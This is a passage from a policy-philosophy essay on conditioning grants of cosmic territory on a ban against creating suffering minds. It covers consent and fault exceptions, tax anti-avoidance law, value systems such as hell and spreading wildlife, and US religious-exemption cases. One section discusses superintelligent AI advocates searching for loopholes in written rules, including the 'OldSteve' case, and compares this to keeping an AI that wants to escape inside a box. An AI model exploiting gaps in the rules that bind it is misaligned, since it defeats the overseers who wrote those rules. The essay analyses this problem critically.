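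*Strict liability*, which requires no fault, is too broad. A community could lose a galaxy because its weather model turned out to contain minds. Drafters can avoid this by using fault to set the penalty. Anyone who discovered a suffering mind would have to relieve its suffering, but only those who had intended the suffering or ignored a known risk of it would forfeit territory. The duty should be to relieve the suffering, not merely to end it, because a community could end it by deleting the victims.

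### Consent, medicine and the pains of a good life

People often consent to pain when they run marathons, fast or climb mountains, and a rule with no exception for consent would close a monastery whose monks choose hard penances. But nobody can consent to being created, and a designer could build minds that agree to anything. A simple exception for consent would therefore permit a city of minds engineered to beg for torment. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that digital minds may differ from us so much that human norms do not always suit them, and consent seems to be one of those norms. The exception could be limited to cases where nobody designed the mind to agree and the mind can end the pain at any time.

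Medical need raises a similar problem. A surgeon who operates without anaesthetic because a remote settlement has run out is not a torturer, but if the exception covers anything done "for treatment", a community could describe centuries of agony as a cure for sin. The drafters could limit the exception to cases where no less painful treatment was available. A digital mind would often have a less painful option, since its owner might be able to turn the pain off during repairs.

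The Space Governance Plan in *AI 2040* suggests a further exception for experiences that are necessary for a strongly positive life. This is stricter than the whole-life test, because it would not excuse the year of torture in the third life above, which the 40 good years did not depend on. It could still excuse grief, if a being that never grieved could not love anyone in the way people do. But what counts as necessary changes with technology. Once engineers can remove the pain of childbirth, a community that keeps its bodies unaltered is accepting pain it could avoid. The rule could therefore outlaw traditional human life unless the drafters name it as a permitted baseline.

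### A fixed definition or a later judge

The drafters could write all these choices into the grant, including the list of indicators and the value of *k*. Recipients would then know what they were accepting, and a distant inspector could apply the rule without asking for instructions. But a fixed definition would not keep up with later science. One based on the 2023 indicators might overlook a kind of feeling that nobody had yet imagined, and a community that wanted to cause suffering would have a strong reason to look for that gap.

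A standard such as "no extreme suffering" would let a later judge use better knowledge, but communities would have less idea what they had agreed to. The universal rights in *AI 2040* show how broadly such a standard might be read. In the discussion under *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, the essay's writer suggests that forcibly aligning one's offspring with oneself could violate those rights. Parents who hope to pass on a strict faith might not know whether a judge would count that as a violation.

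*AI 2040* leans towards leaving the details to a later judge. It says that finding the precise bounds of the ban on torture and slavery might take "non-trivial reflection" by artificial superintelligence, and it lists the exact definition of a negatively valenced experience among the unsolved problems. A commenter objected that an AI able to answer such questions could probably solve most other important problems in philosophy with slightly more time, so the delegates in the scenario could ask it what an ideal civilisation would look like before negotiating a treaty. The commenter also complained that the plan seems to assume superintelligence automatically brings philosophical competence.

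One of the scenario's writers largely agreed. He thought the AIs might well be able to solve nearly all the problems and that people should use them for this, but the team had wanted to sketch concrete answers. He conceded that such competence may be very difficult to achieve and may not arise by default. The scenario relies on many years of people working with roughly human-level AI and, he hopes, making progress on the problem.

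The first part of the objection is weaker against conditional shares. It is at least partly a question of fact which systems can feel and which of their states feel bad. An AI could answer that question even if people with different moral premises still disagreed about what to do with a galaxy. But how much suffering is too much is a moral question, and a judge who settles it after the grant is made is changing the bargain. The grantors could therefore fix the level of severity, the standard of fault and the exceptions in the grant, and let the judge revise only the tests for who can feel and how intensely. They could also name clear violations, such as a simulated hell, that no later ruling could permit.

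The worry about competence remains, because training can shape what an AI says about feelings. In one of Berg and Kaiser's transcripts, the model denied having personal experiences in the same turn that it used the tool to clear the negative pattern. An AI judge trained to believe that software cannot feel could exclude every digital victim without changing the rule's text.

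## Whether a written rule can bind a party that wants what it forbids

A community that wants minds to suffer will look for loopholes in the finished rule, possibly with the help of AI systems far more capable than the people who wrote it. Thomas Cederborg argued in October 2024 that written rules cannot protect reliably under those conditions. He was criticizing the ELYSIUM proposal, in which an AI "advocate" designs a separate utopia for each person within a few baseline rules.

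### Bob, Steve and OldSteve

Cederborg generously assumes that enforcement under Roko's proposal is perfect and that every advocate perfectly represents its person. He then imagines Bob, who does not want to hurt anyone and would prefer a world with no heretics and no suffering. But Bob thinks it important that an ethical AI build his utopia, and he believes that an ethical AI must punish any heretics who exist. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's advocate sets out to punish him.

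The advocate may not torture any mind it creates, and each of those minds must enthusiastically consent to its own creation. The advocate therefore designs OldSteve, the person Steve would have become in certain circumstances. OldSteve consents because he believes he has a moral duty to exist. He then suffers horribly because of the way his own mind works, though nobody tortures him. Steve considers OldSteve a version of himself and finds his suffering horrific, but the advocate has broken neither rule. It can also make many slightly different copies of OldSteve and keep them alive for a long time.

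OldSteve gets past a rule against torture because torture requires a torturer. He would fail an intensity test, which needs no torturer, and he would not qualify for a consent exception that excludes minds designed to agree. Cederborg accepts that drafters can close this particular gap, but he objects that they can close only the gaps they find, and a cleverer opponent can find others. He compares the problem to keeping a clever AI inside a human-built box. If it is important that the AI stays in the box, nobody should build one that wants to leave.

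Some gaps in a written rule are less dangerous than others. If a rule forbids experiences worse than −50, a community that wants misery can create trillions of minds at −49. A limit of −10 would allow only the much milder −9, so a strict enough number contains the harm to each mind. No similar adjustment works against a kind of suffering the drafters never imagined, or a mind that feels pain but shows too few of the listed indicators of sentience.

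### Roko's replies

Roko answered that the problem arises only if the advocates are vastly more capable than the AI systems that check for aggression, and he saw no reason to expect that. Cederborg replied that he had already assumed perfect enforcement. OldSteve breaks no rule, so even the most capable enforcer would leave him alone. Cederborg is right if the enforcer only applies the text. If the enforcer may also consider what the text was meant to prevent, its ability matters again, but somebody would first have to give it that authority and explain how far it extends.

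Roko also suggested that AI systems could help negotiate the baseline rules, which would weaken the premise that the opponent is cleverer than the drafters. Cederborg objected that the baseline, his term for the fallback if talks fail, can favour people who want to hurt others. *A necessary Membrane formalism feature*, which he posted a month earlier, describes Gregg, who believes that any powerful AI must hurt heretics as much as possible. Two people like Gregg who consider each other heretics will never agree on a baseline.

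Grantors can partly avoid this difficulty, because a community may accept a share on terms it dislikes. Grantors would still benefit from AI drafters. But the drafters must close every serious gap, while a community trying to evade the terms needs to find only one and can keep searching for millions of years after the drafters have finished.

Roko also suggested a "cosmic block", which would prevent other utopias from knowing that a person exists. Bob's advocate could not set out to punish Steve if it had never heard of him. Cederborg answered that the advocate would still want to find any heretics. It could learn about Steve from other advocates, or from his influence on friends and colleagues. Removing every trace of him would also mean deleting other people's memories of every conversation about him, and doing this for everyone would damage the evidence that advocates need to work out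 what their own people want.

Roko conceded that Bob's advocate might instead create OldEve, based on someone with a personality close to Steve's, and mistreat her in a way that the torture test would miss. This concession is decisive for conditional shares, because a community that wants suffering minds can invent its victims without knowing about anyone outside its territory.

Roko's other mechanism would let anyone stop a computation by giving up as many resources as someone else spends on it. The mechanism would then destroy both contributions. Roko hoped that this waste would encourage people to negotiate, and that people who hated a computation would use the mechanism to stop it instead of attacking the whole system.

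Cederborg pointed out that people with modest needs could use this mechanism to kill. Suppose that ten people want only a long, simple life, and that everyone starts with one unit of resources. Together they could spend nine units to stop every computation in the utopias of nine people they dislike, and live comfortably on the unit that remains. Similarly, a majority with 55 per cent of all resources could spend 45 to destroy the minority's 45, and still have 10. Roko wanted to forbid threats, as laws against protection rackets do. But these groups would be content to carry out the killings without threatening anyone first.

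The mechanism is no better at protecting minds inside a private computer. These minds own nothing to pay with, so an outsider must learn about them and be willing to pay for their release. If privacy rules hide OldSteve from Steve, Steve cannot buy his release.

Roko admitted he had no fully satisfactory answer. He thought informed consent was the neatest boundary, perhaps with a test of how much of a mind's existence is miserable, but he did not think it could be sharp. He also pointed to Scott Alexander's Archipelago, where every child learns about other communities and how to leave. Cederborg replied that OldSteve already has all the relevant information. Leaving would not help him much, because the cause of his suffering would go with him.

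### Changing what powerful agents want

Cederborg concludes that Steve's safety depends more on what Bob's advocate wants to do to him than on what the rules forbid. He would therefore give each person meaningful influence over any preferences a powerful AI adopts about that person. Steve could then prevent an AI from adopting the aim of punishing him, so the AI would have no reason to search for loopholes.

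Giving people control over everything they care about leads to contradictions, since two people may want an AI to treat the same historical monument in incompatible ways. *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* avoids this by giving each person a say only over preferences about themselves. The AI may still do something to the monument that appals them, so Cederborg considers this kind of influence necessary for safety but far from sufficient. Gregg would reject it on sincere moral grounds, because it would stop AI systems from adopting the aims he thinks they must have.

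Roko objected that sharing influence over a single agent's preferences would cause much more conflict than giving people separate places to control. Conditional shares face a larger difficulty, because Cederborg designed his proposal to protect people who already exist. A suffering mind cannot object to a preference that someone adopts before creating that mind, and a general wish to create miserable minds refers to nobody in particular. A trustee would have to speak for possible victims and would need some account of what counts as harming them, which brings back much of the drafting problem.

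The proposal could also undermine the promise that a conduct condition leaves beliefs alone. Grantors could limit the damage by applying the proposal only to the AI systems a community builds. Members could still believe in punishment after death, but could not build a superintelligent agent whose aim was to carry it out. This would be another ban on an act, though someone would have to examine the agent's aims to enforce it. Limiting the proposal in this way would not help if the members were themselves superintelligent digital minds.

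*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) offers a different way to influence what an agent tries to do. It argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by everyone with a stake, instead of the preferences of a user or of humanity as a whole. Such an advocate might resemble an architect who will design almost any house for a client but refuses to design a torture chamber. It would not look for loopholes for Bob because that would not be part of its job. But Bob believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics, so it would be difficult to persuade him to accept this advocate. Someone would also have to make sure that he did not replace it later.

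### What law has learned about evasion

Lawyers deal with a milder form of this problem. Contracts are almost always incomplete because nobody can foresee every event, writing terms for those they can foresee takes time and money, and some terms would be useless because no court could check whether the parties had kept them. Law and custom fill many of the gaps. If a builder agrees to put eight windows in a house and installs them all in the cellar, a judge can see that something is wrong without a clause about cellars, because the judge, the builder and the owner all know what windows are for. A community that regards agony as justice may not share the assumptions that would fill the gaps in a grant.

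Tax law is a closer comparison, because taxpayers pay skilled advisers to find transactions that obey the words of a statute but defeat its purpose. The law firm BLG (2023) explains that Canada's general anti-avoidance rule applies when someone enters a transaction mainly to obtain a tax benefit and the result misuses or abuses the statute. A court first identifies the "object, spirit and purpose" of the relevant provision, then decides whether the transaction frustrated it.

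The Supreme Court of Canada applied the rule in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023). A struggling drug research company had about $90 million of unused losses and other tax credits, but too little income to use them. Canadian law allows companies to set past losses against later profits, but generally withdraws that right if someone else acquires control and changes the business. Matco Capital, a venture capital firm, therefore avoided becoming the majority shareholder. It still gained considerable influence through an investment agreement, and helped turn the company into an investment business that claimed nearly $65 million of the old losses and credits. The court ruled that Matco had achieved the "functional equivalent" of acquiring control, and denied the deductions.

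Grantors could write a similar clause, forbidding any arrangement whose main purpose is to achieve the equivalent of what the rule prohibits. It would cover OldSteve even if none of the drafters had imagined him. Cederborg's argument is weaker against such a clause than against a list of forbidden acts, but the judge must still be able to recognise an equivalent. If an opponent understood minds much better than the judge did, the opponent could produce suffering that the judge would not recognise.

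The clause would also make it harder for honest communities to know what they may do. According to York University's *The GAAR applied* (2023), Canada's rule "invariably injects some uncertainty", and the tax lawyer Lorne Saltman expects the *Deans Knight* decision to strengthen that criticism. The Tax Court found no abuse in the transactions, but the Federal Court of Appeal did, and the Supreme Court agreed with the appeal court by seven votes to one. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, Parliament had added a specific provision against this kind of planning, according to EY's *Supreme Court of Canada applies GAAR in Deans Knight* (2023). The provision made the law clearer for later taxpayers, but Parliament added it only after someone had found the gap.

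Uncertainty is easier to tolerate in tax law because the penalty is usually modest. Under the anti-avoidance rule, the company lost only deductions that the court thought it should never have had. A community that lost a galaxy over a disputed simulation would have a much stronger complaint. Roko observed that the state's use of law against individuals is now generally a bigger problem than individuals who are too powerful to police. A judge with a vague clause and the power to confiscate territory could make the first problem much worse. Grantors could reduce this danger by using the general clause only to stop an activity and relieve its victims, and reserving forfeiture for violations named in advance. But stopping the activity would not undo the years of agony it had already caused, whereas a government can collect unpaid tax years later.

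### Harm as an aim and harm as a by-product

Cederborg's argument applies most strongly to communities that want the forbidden result. Historians who simulate a war want an accurate account of it, and the soldiers' pain is a by-product, so they would lose little by switching to equally accurate soldiers who felt nothing. A community that runs a simulated hell as punishment would refuse to make that switch, because it wants the people there to suffer.

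In the model used earlier to compare the grantors' options, the value of a conditional share depends heavily on whether the community wants what the rule forbids. Suppose a rule covers 999 of every 1,000 equally common ways of producing suffering. A community that produces suffering by accident will do so in a way the rule does not cover about once in 1,000 times. With harm at 10 and the other figures unchanged, this leakage of 0.1 per cent makes the conditional share worth 0.948 to the grantors. A community that wants suffering can find a method the rule does not cover and use it every time. Leakage is then 100 per cent, and the conditional share is worth −1.25, slightly less than free inclusion, because the grantors also spend resources on enforcement that achieves nothing.

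Grantors can offer a conditional share without being certain that Cederborg is wrong. The earlier leakage limits, about 20 per cent at a harm of 10 and 0.2 per cent at 1,000, also apply to the chance that the community will find such a gap. Below those limits, the conditional share is still better than an exclusion that works. Exclusion may also fail, since a community clever enough to defeat any written rule may be clever enough to take territory by force.

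A community that causes suffering only as a by-product can still have a reason to evade the rule. If simulating soldiers who feel nothing took twice as much computing power, the historians might also look for a loophole. But they would be just as happy with a more efficient method that caused no suffering, so grantors could solve the problem by developing one and sharing it. This would not work with a community whose aim is suffering.

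Grantors therefore have a strong reason to find out what each community wants, even though a conduct condition is supposed to regulate only what the community does. A general clause based on purpose gives them another reason, because a judge deciding what a simulation was for will naturally consider what its owners believe. The grantors could drop the purpose test and judge results alone, but the historians would then face a vague standard and could not argue in their defence that they had meant no harm.

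Asking communities whether they want others to suffer would not work well, even if they answered honestly. Bob would say no, but the danger comes from what his beliefs require of a powerful AI, which he may not have worked out. To find people like him, the grantors would have to study every community's doctrines and predict what each would demand of a superintelligent agent. If they then watched some communities more closely as a result, two communities that ran identical simulations under the same written rule could be treated differently because of their beliefs.

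## Working out what the rule takes from different value systems

Grantors who study a community's doctrines for signs of danger will also learn how much it would lose by obeying the rule. Two communities can receive equal territory under identically worded rules and still achieve very different amounts of what they hoped for. Retained value, meaning how much of a community's aims survives the rule, roughly measures this difference.

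### A way to estimate retained value

Grantors can list what a community wants from its share and weight each item, with the weights adding up to 1. The weights should be the community's own, however odd they look to outsiders. For each item the rule forbids, the grantors then estimate what fraction of its value the best permitted substitute would provide to the people who wanted the original. A permitted item counts for its full weight, and a forbidden one counts for its weight times that fraction.

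Suppose a community wants to spread wildlife through space. It puts 0.7 of the weight on animals living on new planets, 0.2 on Earth's own wildlife and 0.1 on plants and microbes elsewhere, and the rule forbids only the animals on new planets. If robot animals would satisfy a fifth of the wish for those animals, retained value is 0.2 + 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.2), or 44 per cent. If the community regards robots as worthless fakes, retained value is 30 per cent.

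Adding up the value of separate items gives the wrong total when the items depend on one another. A detective novel without its last chapter, for example, loses more than one chapter's share of its value. Asking members about a gamble avoids this problem. They choose between a guaranteed share with the rule and a lottery that gives them the same share without the rule with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. Retained value is the *p* at which they find the two equally good. But people answer such questions inconsistently, and a community that hopes for an exemption will exaggerate its loss. Writings from before any offer of territory are harder to slant, so they are a good place to start.

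Retained value can be low even if the forbidden activity would use little of the share. A hell might occupy one planet in a million and matter more to its builders than all the other planets.

As with the search for loopholes, what the rule takes from a value system depends largely on whether suffering is part of its aim. *The Evolution of Retribution*, a philosophical paper about hell, distinguishes two reasons for running a marathon. A runner who simply wants to finish would lose nothing by taking a painkiller that made the training painless, but the same pill would defeat the purpose for a runner who wants to finish by overcoming adversity.

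The four cases below use a version of the rule that applies an intensity test, bans starting (but not tolerating) evolution that is likely to produce suffering minds, and allows pain that people choose and can end.

### Punishment after death

Christian thinkers hold very different views of hell, and nearly all theologians find the popular picture of reward for the good and punishment for the bad too simple, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought*. Christians therefore have no single retained value. Grantors need to know who a given community believes is supposed to do the punishing.

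In Book XXI of *The City of God* (Standard Ebooks edition), Augustine replies to critics who thought it unjust to punish a brief sin for ever. He points out that no legal system limits a sentence to the time the crime took, and that an execution removes someone from society permanently. He also holds that the first human sin left everyone deserving condemnation, from which only grace can deliver them. The doctrine is extremely severe, but it doesn't require believers to build anything, because God passes judgment and miraculously gives the damned bodies that burn without being consumed.

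The saved only watch the punishment of the damned. According to New Advent's *Question 94. The relations of the saints towards the damned*, from the supplement to Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae* that someone else compiled from his early work, the saints see the punishments clearly and rejoice in God's justice and their own escape, but not in the pain as such. In CCEL's *Why the sufferings of the wicked will not be cause of grief*, part of a sermon, the American preacher Jonathan Edwards likewise contrasts the saints with the devil, who delights in misery for its own sake.

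*An Anselmian Defense of Hell* (Haratine and Smith, 2023) defends hell using the ideas of the medieval theologian Anselm. In its account, sinners gain happiness they do not deserve and refuse to submit to God. Punishment restores the order they disturbed by taking that happiness away and subjecting them to God's will. The paper leaves open whether God imposes the suffering or permits it as the natural result of separation from him, but neither requires humans to run a hell.

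A community that holds any of these views loses almost nothing under the rule. It may preach damnation as fiercely as it likes. It may even stage hell with figures that cannot feel, because a warning only has to affect its audience.

Other believers might want to carry out the punishment themselves. Aquinas offers a possible justification in *Of Vengeance*, where he argues that a ruler who punishes within the limits of his office uses power granted by God. A community's government could claim that office. But Aquinas also argues that anyone who takes vengeance outside the divinely appointed order usurps God's role, that punishment in this life is mainly medicinal, and that human courts should never flog or kill a person who is not at fault. A mind created to be punished has done nothing wrong, so a follower of Aquinas would need real wrongdoers, which limits the number of victims. Augustine's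 doctrine of inherited guilt could remove that limit if believers counted digital minds among Adam's descendants.

Some people say they want humans to create a hell if none exists. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a survey of 1,084 people in which 11 to 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it. About 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such statements, although most people in China are atheist or agnostic, so the wish evidently doesn't depend on religious belief. Agreeing with a survey statement is very different from giving up part of a galaxy to create a hell, but grantors who looked only at religious communities would miss many of the people who might try.

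Unfeeling stand-ins are useless to people who would build a place of punishment. Haratine and Smith follow Anselm in holding that something punishes a person only if it goes against that person's will, and stand-ins have no will. Deprivation is a more promising substitute. If punishment works by taking away undeserved happiness, a prison could do some of this without causing agony. It would still disappoint anyone who thinks justice demands the worst possible punishment forever.

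*The Evolution of Retribution* offers an argument that might change such people's minds. A very long but finite punishment would deter almost any crime, so defenders of an endless hell must claim that punishment has value apart from its consequences. Their main evidence is the strong feeling that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, but people probably evolved that feeling because a reputation for retaliation deterred enemies. If so, the feeling is poor evidence that punishment is valuable in itself. Grantors may find this argument convincing, but they cannot count it towards retained value until the community is convinced too, because they are measuring what its members want now.

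### Wild nature, on Earth and elsewhere

*Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022) explains that the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston finds value in the continuation of Earth's evolutionary history and also in natural processes on lifeless worlds. Some defenders of nature openly accept its cruelty. Ned Hettinger, quoted in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013), writes that respect for nature "includes painful killings for the purpose of life support".

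The economist Yew-Kwang Ng and the philosopher Oscar Horta, both cited in *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, are among those who have drawn attention to how most wild animals live. According to the paper, the great majority of sentient animals alive at any moment will die before adulthood, often from hunger, disease or injury. This is hard to avoid when animals produce many young. If a pair of fish produces 10,000 young and the population stays the same size, on average 9,998 of them die without replacing their parents. It is uncertain how many of those fish can feel anything.

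Rolston's readers could want opposite things from a share. Some would leave other worlds as they are. They lose nothing, because the rule forbids them only what they already oppose. The rule doesn't affect Earth's wildlife either. Others want to spread life to other worlds. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, quotes the space enthusiast Marshall Savage, who thought failing to spread life would be "a crime of unutterable magnitude". The quoted lines mention soil, grass, flowers and forests but no animals, so a planet of plants might satisfy more of his wish than his language suggests.

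People who defend seeding sometimes argue that if suffering is a reason not to create new wildlife, it is also a reason to destroy the wildlife we have. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* answers that condemning a couple who plan to conceive and abandon a child doesn't mean wanting to kill orphans. Another defence is that wild animals may enjoy their lives on balance, as some researchers think, though the paper finds their evidence weak. Under an intensity test, a positive balance wouldn't be enough to justify seeding, because a planet of mostly contented animals would still have some that were eaten alive.

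Seeders can also accept that the animals would suffer but argue that a living planet is worth it. The paper calls this presumptuous, because seeding would bring creatures into existence for reasons unrelated to how their lives feel to them. A seeder might reply that the first animals on Earth didn't choose to exist either. The paper's stronger argument is that people who leave a planet alone can still seed it later, but they can hardly remove the life once it has spread. The ban might then only delay patient seeders, if someone eventually learns to build ecosystems without severe suffering, though nobody has yet shown that this is likely.

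Substitutes are available in the meantime, but each leaves out something that matters to people who love nature:

- **Plants and microbes.** A planet without sentient life would obey the rule at first. But pain is an efficient way to steer animals away from danger, so *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* expects natural selection to produce it again. Someone would have to watch the planet and intervene for as long as it had life, and it would no longer be wild.
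- **Robots and simulations.** Tomasik suggests lifelike robot animals whose capacity to suffer switches off when something eats them, or virtual animals in which the computer skips the suffering. He admits that robots might need to suffer a little in order to function. He also notes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett was glad to have predators in his woods, even unseen ones, and would be less satisfied with "robot beasties".
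- **Earth alone.** Baum and Owe propose preserving Earth and its surroundings while converting the rest of the reachable cosmos into whatever has most moral value. They argue that this costs the converters little, since the Sun is one of at least 100 billion stars in a galaxy that is itself one of at least 100 billion.

People who value evolutionary history have a reason for Dennett's preference, though it could look like sentimentality. A robot wolf was designed and manufactured, so it has no ancestry, much as a perfect copy of a painting lacks the original's past.

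The value of an exemption for Earth to a community depends on how much it values additional living planets. If it hopes for 1,000 living planets and values them equally, Earth alone gives it 0.1 per cent of the possible value. If the first planet instead provides half of that value, and each further one provides half of what remains, Earth alone gives it about 50 per cent.

### Tomasik's bargain over wild animals

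Tomasik uses a dispute between deep ecologists and animal welfarists to show how enemies can gain from compromise. Deep ecologists want to keep Earth's ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most habitats disappear. In his example, the two sides are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, and each has an even chance of winning. Each side rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50 from the race.

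In the compromise, the welfarists remove 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals but start with those that matter least to the ecologists, such as insects that large animals don't depend on. They keep some of every species and add robots and painless simulations. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists would find this about 60 per cent as good as winning. Each side would then be guaranteed about 60 per cent of the value of winning, instead of an expected 50 per cent.

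The gain depends on the ecologists caring more about diversity and majestic animals than about sheer numbers, so that they lose little from their first concessions. Tomasik draws this as a curve on which the ecologists score 100 − *A*²/100 when the welfarists score *A*. An equal division then gives each side about 62. If one side always lost exactly as much as the other gained, the curve would be a straight line, and an equal division would give each side 50, no better than the race.

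Tomasik also assumes that each side is equally likely to win. If the ecologists instead had an 80 per cent chance of winning, one standard bargaining formula would give them about 88 and the welfarists about 34. He also assumes both sides would keep the deal. But he leaves out the losses from the fight itself, and counting them would make compromise more attractive.

Some parties would still refuse. If a group values territory by the square of its size, half of everything is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole, so it would rather take a 50% chance of getting everything. Tomasik thinks such groups are rare. A more common obstacle is that people often become more stubborn when offered money to give up something sacred, though they may trade it for something else sacred. So grantors who want nature lovers to give up seeding might do better to offer permanent protection for Earth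 than an extra galaxy.

The value of 60 that ecologists retain under Tomasik's bargain does not apply to a conduct condition. His bargain lets 40 per cent of the suffering animals remain, while the condition leaves Earth's existing wildlife alone but forbids any new suffering animals. Ecologists who care only about Earth would do much better under the condition. Those who want to fill other planets with animals would do worse, and if the grant were worth only 44 to them, they would prefer an even chance of winning everything.

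### Lives that need hardship

Some people think that a life without struggle is hardly worth living. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Friedrich Nietzsche credited the discipline of great suffering with every advance humanity had made and ridiculed the wish to abolish suffering. Tomasik's list of groups that might compete for the future includes "fun theorists", who want minds to explore harder and harder challenges.

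Some people who praise struggle still want it to end. Augustine thought it better to fight one's vices than to surrender to them, but he longed for a peace in which the fight would be over. A community that followed him would lose nothing if its world had less temptation and pain. A painless substitute would not satisfy Nietzsche's admirers, or the runner who wants to overcome adversity, because they value the adversity itself.

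The rule limits how bad an experience may be, but not how difficult or dangerous life is. Settlers could still choose a freezing planet, fail at their life's work or die on a mountain. A device that dulled pain only when the pain approached the forbidden level would leave all of these possible. Fun theorists would probably lose very little, since a problem can be hard without being agonising.

Some admirers of hardship would call such a device a cheat. They might say that it changes the experience even if it is never used, as a safety net does for an acrobat. An adult who feels this way can usually refuse the device under the exception for chosen pain. The serious conflict is over children, because a child born on the freezing planet has not chosen the pain of living there. A community may believe that character forms only when people face extremes they did not choose. Ordinary hardship in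 childhood would still be legal, but if the community thinks that only the worst suffering produces greatness, the rule forbids the upbringing the community values most.

### Bringing back the past

Historians who simulate wars may be only one of many groups that run simulations. Tomasik expects that an advanced civilisation might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet to estimate what alien life is like, or run detailed imaginary battles to plan for real ones. People might also simulate nature because they find it beautiful.

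A community that wants knowledge can often use simulated figures that feel nothing. Where good records survive, a computer can replay what a soldier did, as a film would, without working out what he was thinking. When the record is missing, or someone asks what would have happened if a general had turned left, the computer must predict people's choices. A rough model may be enough to predict an army's movements, but a more detailed prediction requires the model to reproduce more of each person's thinking. If computational functionalism is right, a figure that performs all the relevant computations feels what the soldier felt, even if the historians didn't intend it to.

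Skipping the worst moments in a simulation, as Tomasik suggests for virtual animals, works less well for people. A prisoner tortured on Monday behaves differently on Tuesday. The simulation would need to give him the memory and the fear without the torture, and the fear alone might be bad enough to break the rule.

Evolution presents a similar problem, because pain affects which animals survive. If the programmers remove pain, different animals may evolve. They could still simulate the period before anything could feel, which covers most of the history of life on Earth but not the dinosaurs.

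A few communities might want the past itself rather than knowledge of it. Suppose a community wants to give the dead another life. Unfeeling figures would be worthless to it, since nobody would have come back. But if the technology allowed, the community could restore people with their memories and give them a good life from then on, without making them live through the plague again. This would satisfy anyone who wanted to rescue the dead, but not someone who thought the past deserved to exist again exactly as it was. That person would consider every omission a falsification, and the rule would forbid recreating most of human history.

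### One rule, unequal losses

The retained values below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured any of them:

| Value system | If it accepts substitutes | If it rejects them as fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves punishment to God | 100% | 100% |
| Wants to punish sinners itself | 30% | 10% |
| Wants other worlds left untouched | 100% | 100% |
| Wants wild animals on other planets | 44% | 30% |
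| Values hardship that people choose | 95% | 90% |
| Values extreme hardship for everyone | 50% | 20% |
| Re-creates the past to learn from it | 90% | 60% |
| Wants the past to exist again exactly | 30% | 5% |

Communities that look alike from outside can be far apart in the table, such as two congregations that read the same verses about hell, or two groups of nature lovers that campaign together to save the same forest. A rule worded the same for everyone can take nothing from one community and nearly everything from another, whether or not a heavy loss amounts to exclusion.

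## How courts tell a neutral rule from disguised exclusion

Judges have long dealt with rules that heavily burden one religion but don't burden most people. They must distinguish genuine limits on conduct from *disguised exclusion*, a rule framed as a limit on conduct that shuts out a particular value system in aim or effect. American courts have decided an especially long line of these cases because the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "prohibiting the free exercise" of religion. For much of that history, they have given more weight to why a rule exists and whom else it binds than to how much a believer loses by obeying it.

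### Belief and action

The first case concerned polygamy, the Mormon practice that Congress later made Utah renounce. A jury in Utah Territory convicted George Reynolds, a Mormon, of bigamy. He argued that his religion commanded his second marriage. In *Reynolds v. United States* (1879), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It held that laws may not interfere with religious belief but may interfere with practice, since otherwise every citizen could "become a law unto himself". The justices asked whether a government would have to permit human sacrifice if someone sincerely believed worship required it.

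A conduct condition relies on the same distinction between belief and act, and the Court's example of human sacrifice is similar to a simulated hell, which such a condition might forbid. But the distinction gives little protection to a religion that consists mostly of practices. It also doesn't show whether lawmakers chose the forbidden act for honest reasons. The 1862 statute that banned bigamy in the territories also annulled acts of Utah's legislature that supported the Mormon Church, and the Court's opinion disparaged polygamy as a custom of Asian and African peoples. But bigamy was already a crime throughout the states, so Congress was holding Mormons to a rule that already applied to other Americans.

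### When believers could claim exemptions

Adell Sherbert, a Seventh-day Adventist, lost her job at a South Carolina mill because she would not work on Saturdays, and the state refused her unemployment benefits. The Supreme Court ruled in her favour in *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963). Under the test, as summarised in The Volokh Conspiracy's *When Does the Free Exercise Clause Mandate Religious Exemptions?*, religious objectors generally get an exemption unless refusing it is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling government interest. Lawyers call this kind of test *strict scrutiny*. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Court exempted Amish parents from a state law requiring school attendance until 16, allowing them to take their children out after the eighth grade.

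This approach gives weight to what the believer loses, but it would do little for a community that wanted to run a simulated hell. Preventing torment is about as compelling as an interest can be, and no milder rule would protect the victims. Sherbert's exemption cost the state some money, whereas an exemption here would let the owners torment the minds inside the simulation. Nature lovers who hoped to seed planets would have a better case, because they could ask whether the grantors had tried anything short of a ban.

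*Sherbert* also weakens the argument that grantors may attach any condition they like to a share because it is a gift. Unemployment benefits were a gift in much the same sense, and the Court still treated the condition on them as a burden on Sherbert's religion.

### Laws that bind everyone alike

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990) ended most claims to exemptions of this kind. A private drug rehabilitation organisation fired Alfred Smith and Galen Black for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, at a Native American Church ceremony, and Oregon denied them unemployment benefits. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the nine justices, held that religion does not excuse anyone from a *neutral law of general applicability*, meaning a law that does not target a religion and applies to everyone. Because Oregon could make peyote use a crime for everyone, it could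 also deny benefits to people fired for it.

Scalia thought that a general right to exemptions would let believers ignore any law that lacked a compelling justification. Protecting only a faith's central practices would not solve this, he argued, because judges should not decide which practices are central. He distinguished earlier cases that had granted exemptions. *Yoder* had also involved the rights of parents, and unemployment schemes, as the Congressional Research Service's *Fulton v. Philadelphia* explains, already had officials deciding case by case whether to apply the rules. Under his approach, a state still could not ban an act only when people do it for religious reasons, for example by outlawing the casting of statues for worship.

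*Smith* suggests that grantors should first ban the creation of suffering minds everywhere, including in their own territory, and only then make obeying the ban a condition of receiving a share. If the condition binds only recipients, it looks much more like the one South Carolina imposed on Sherbert.

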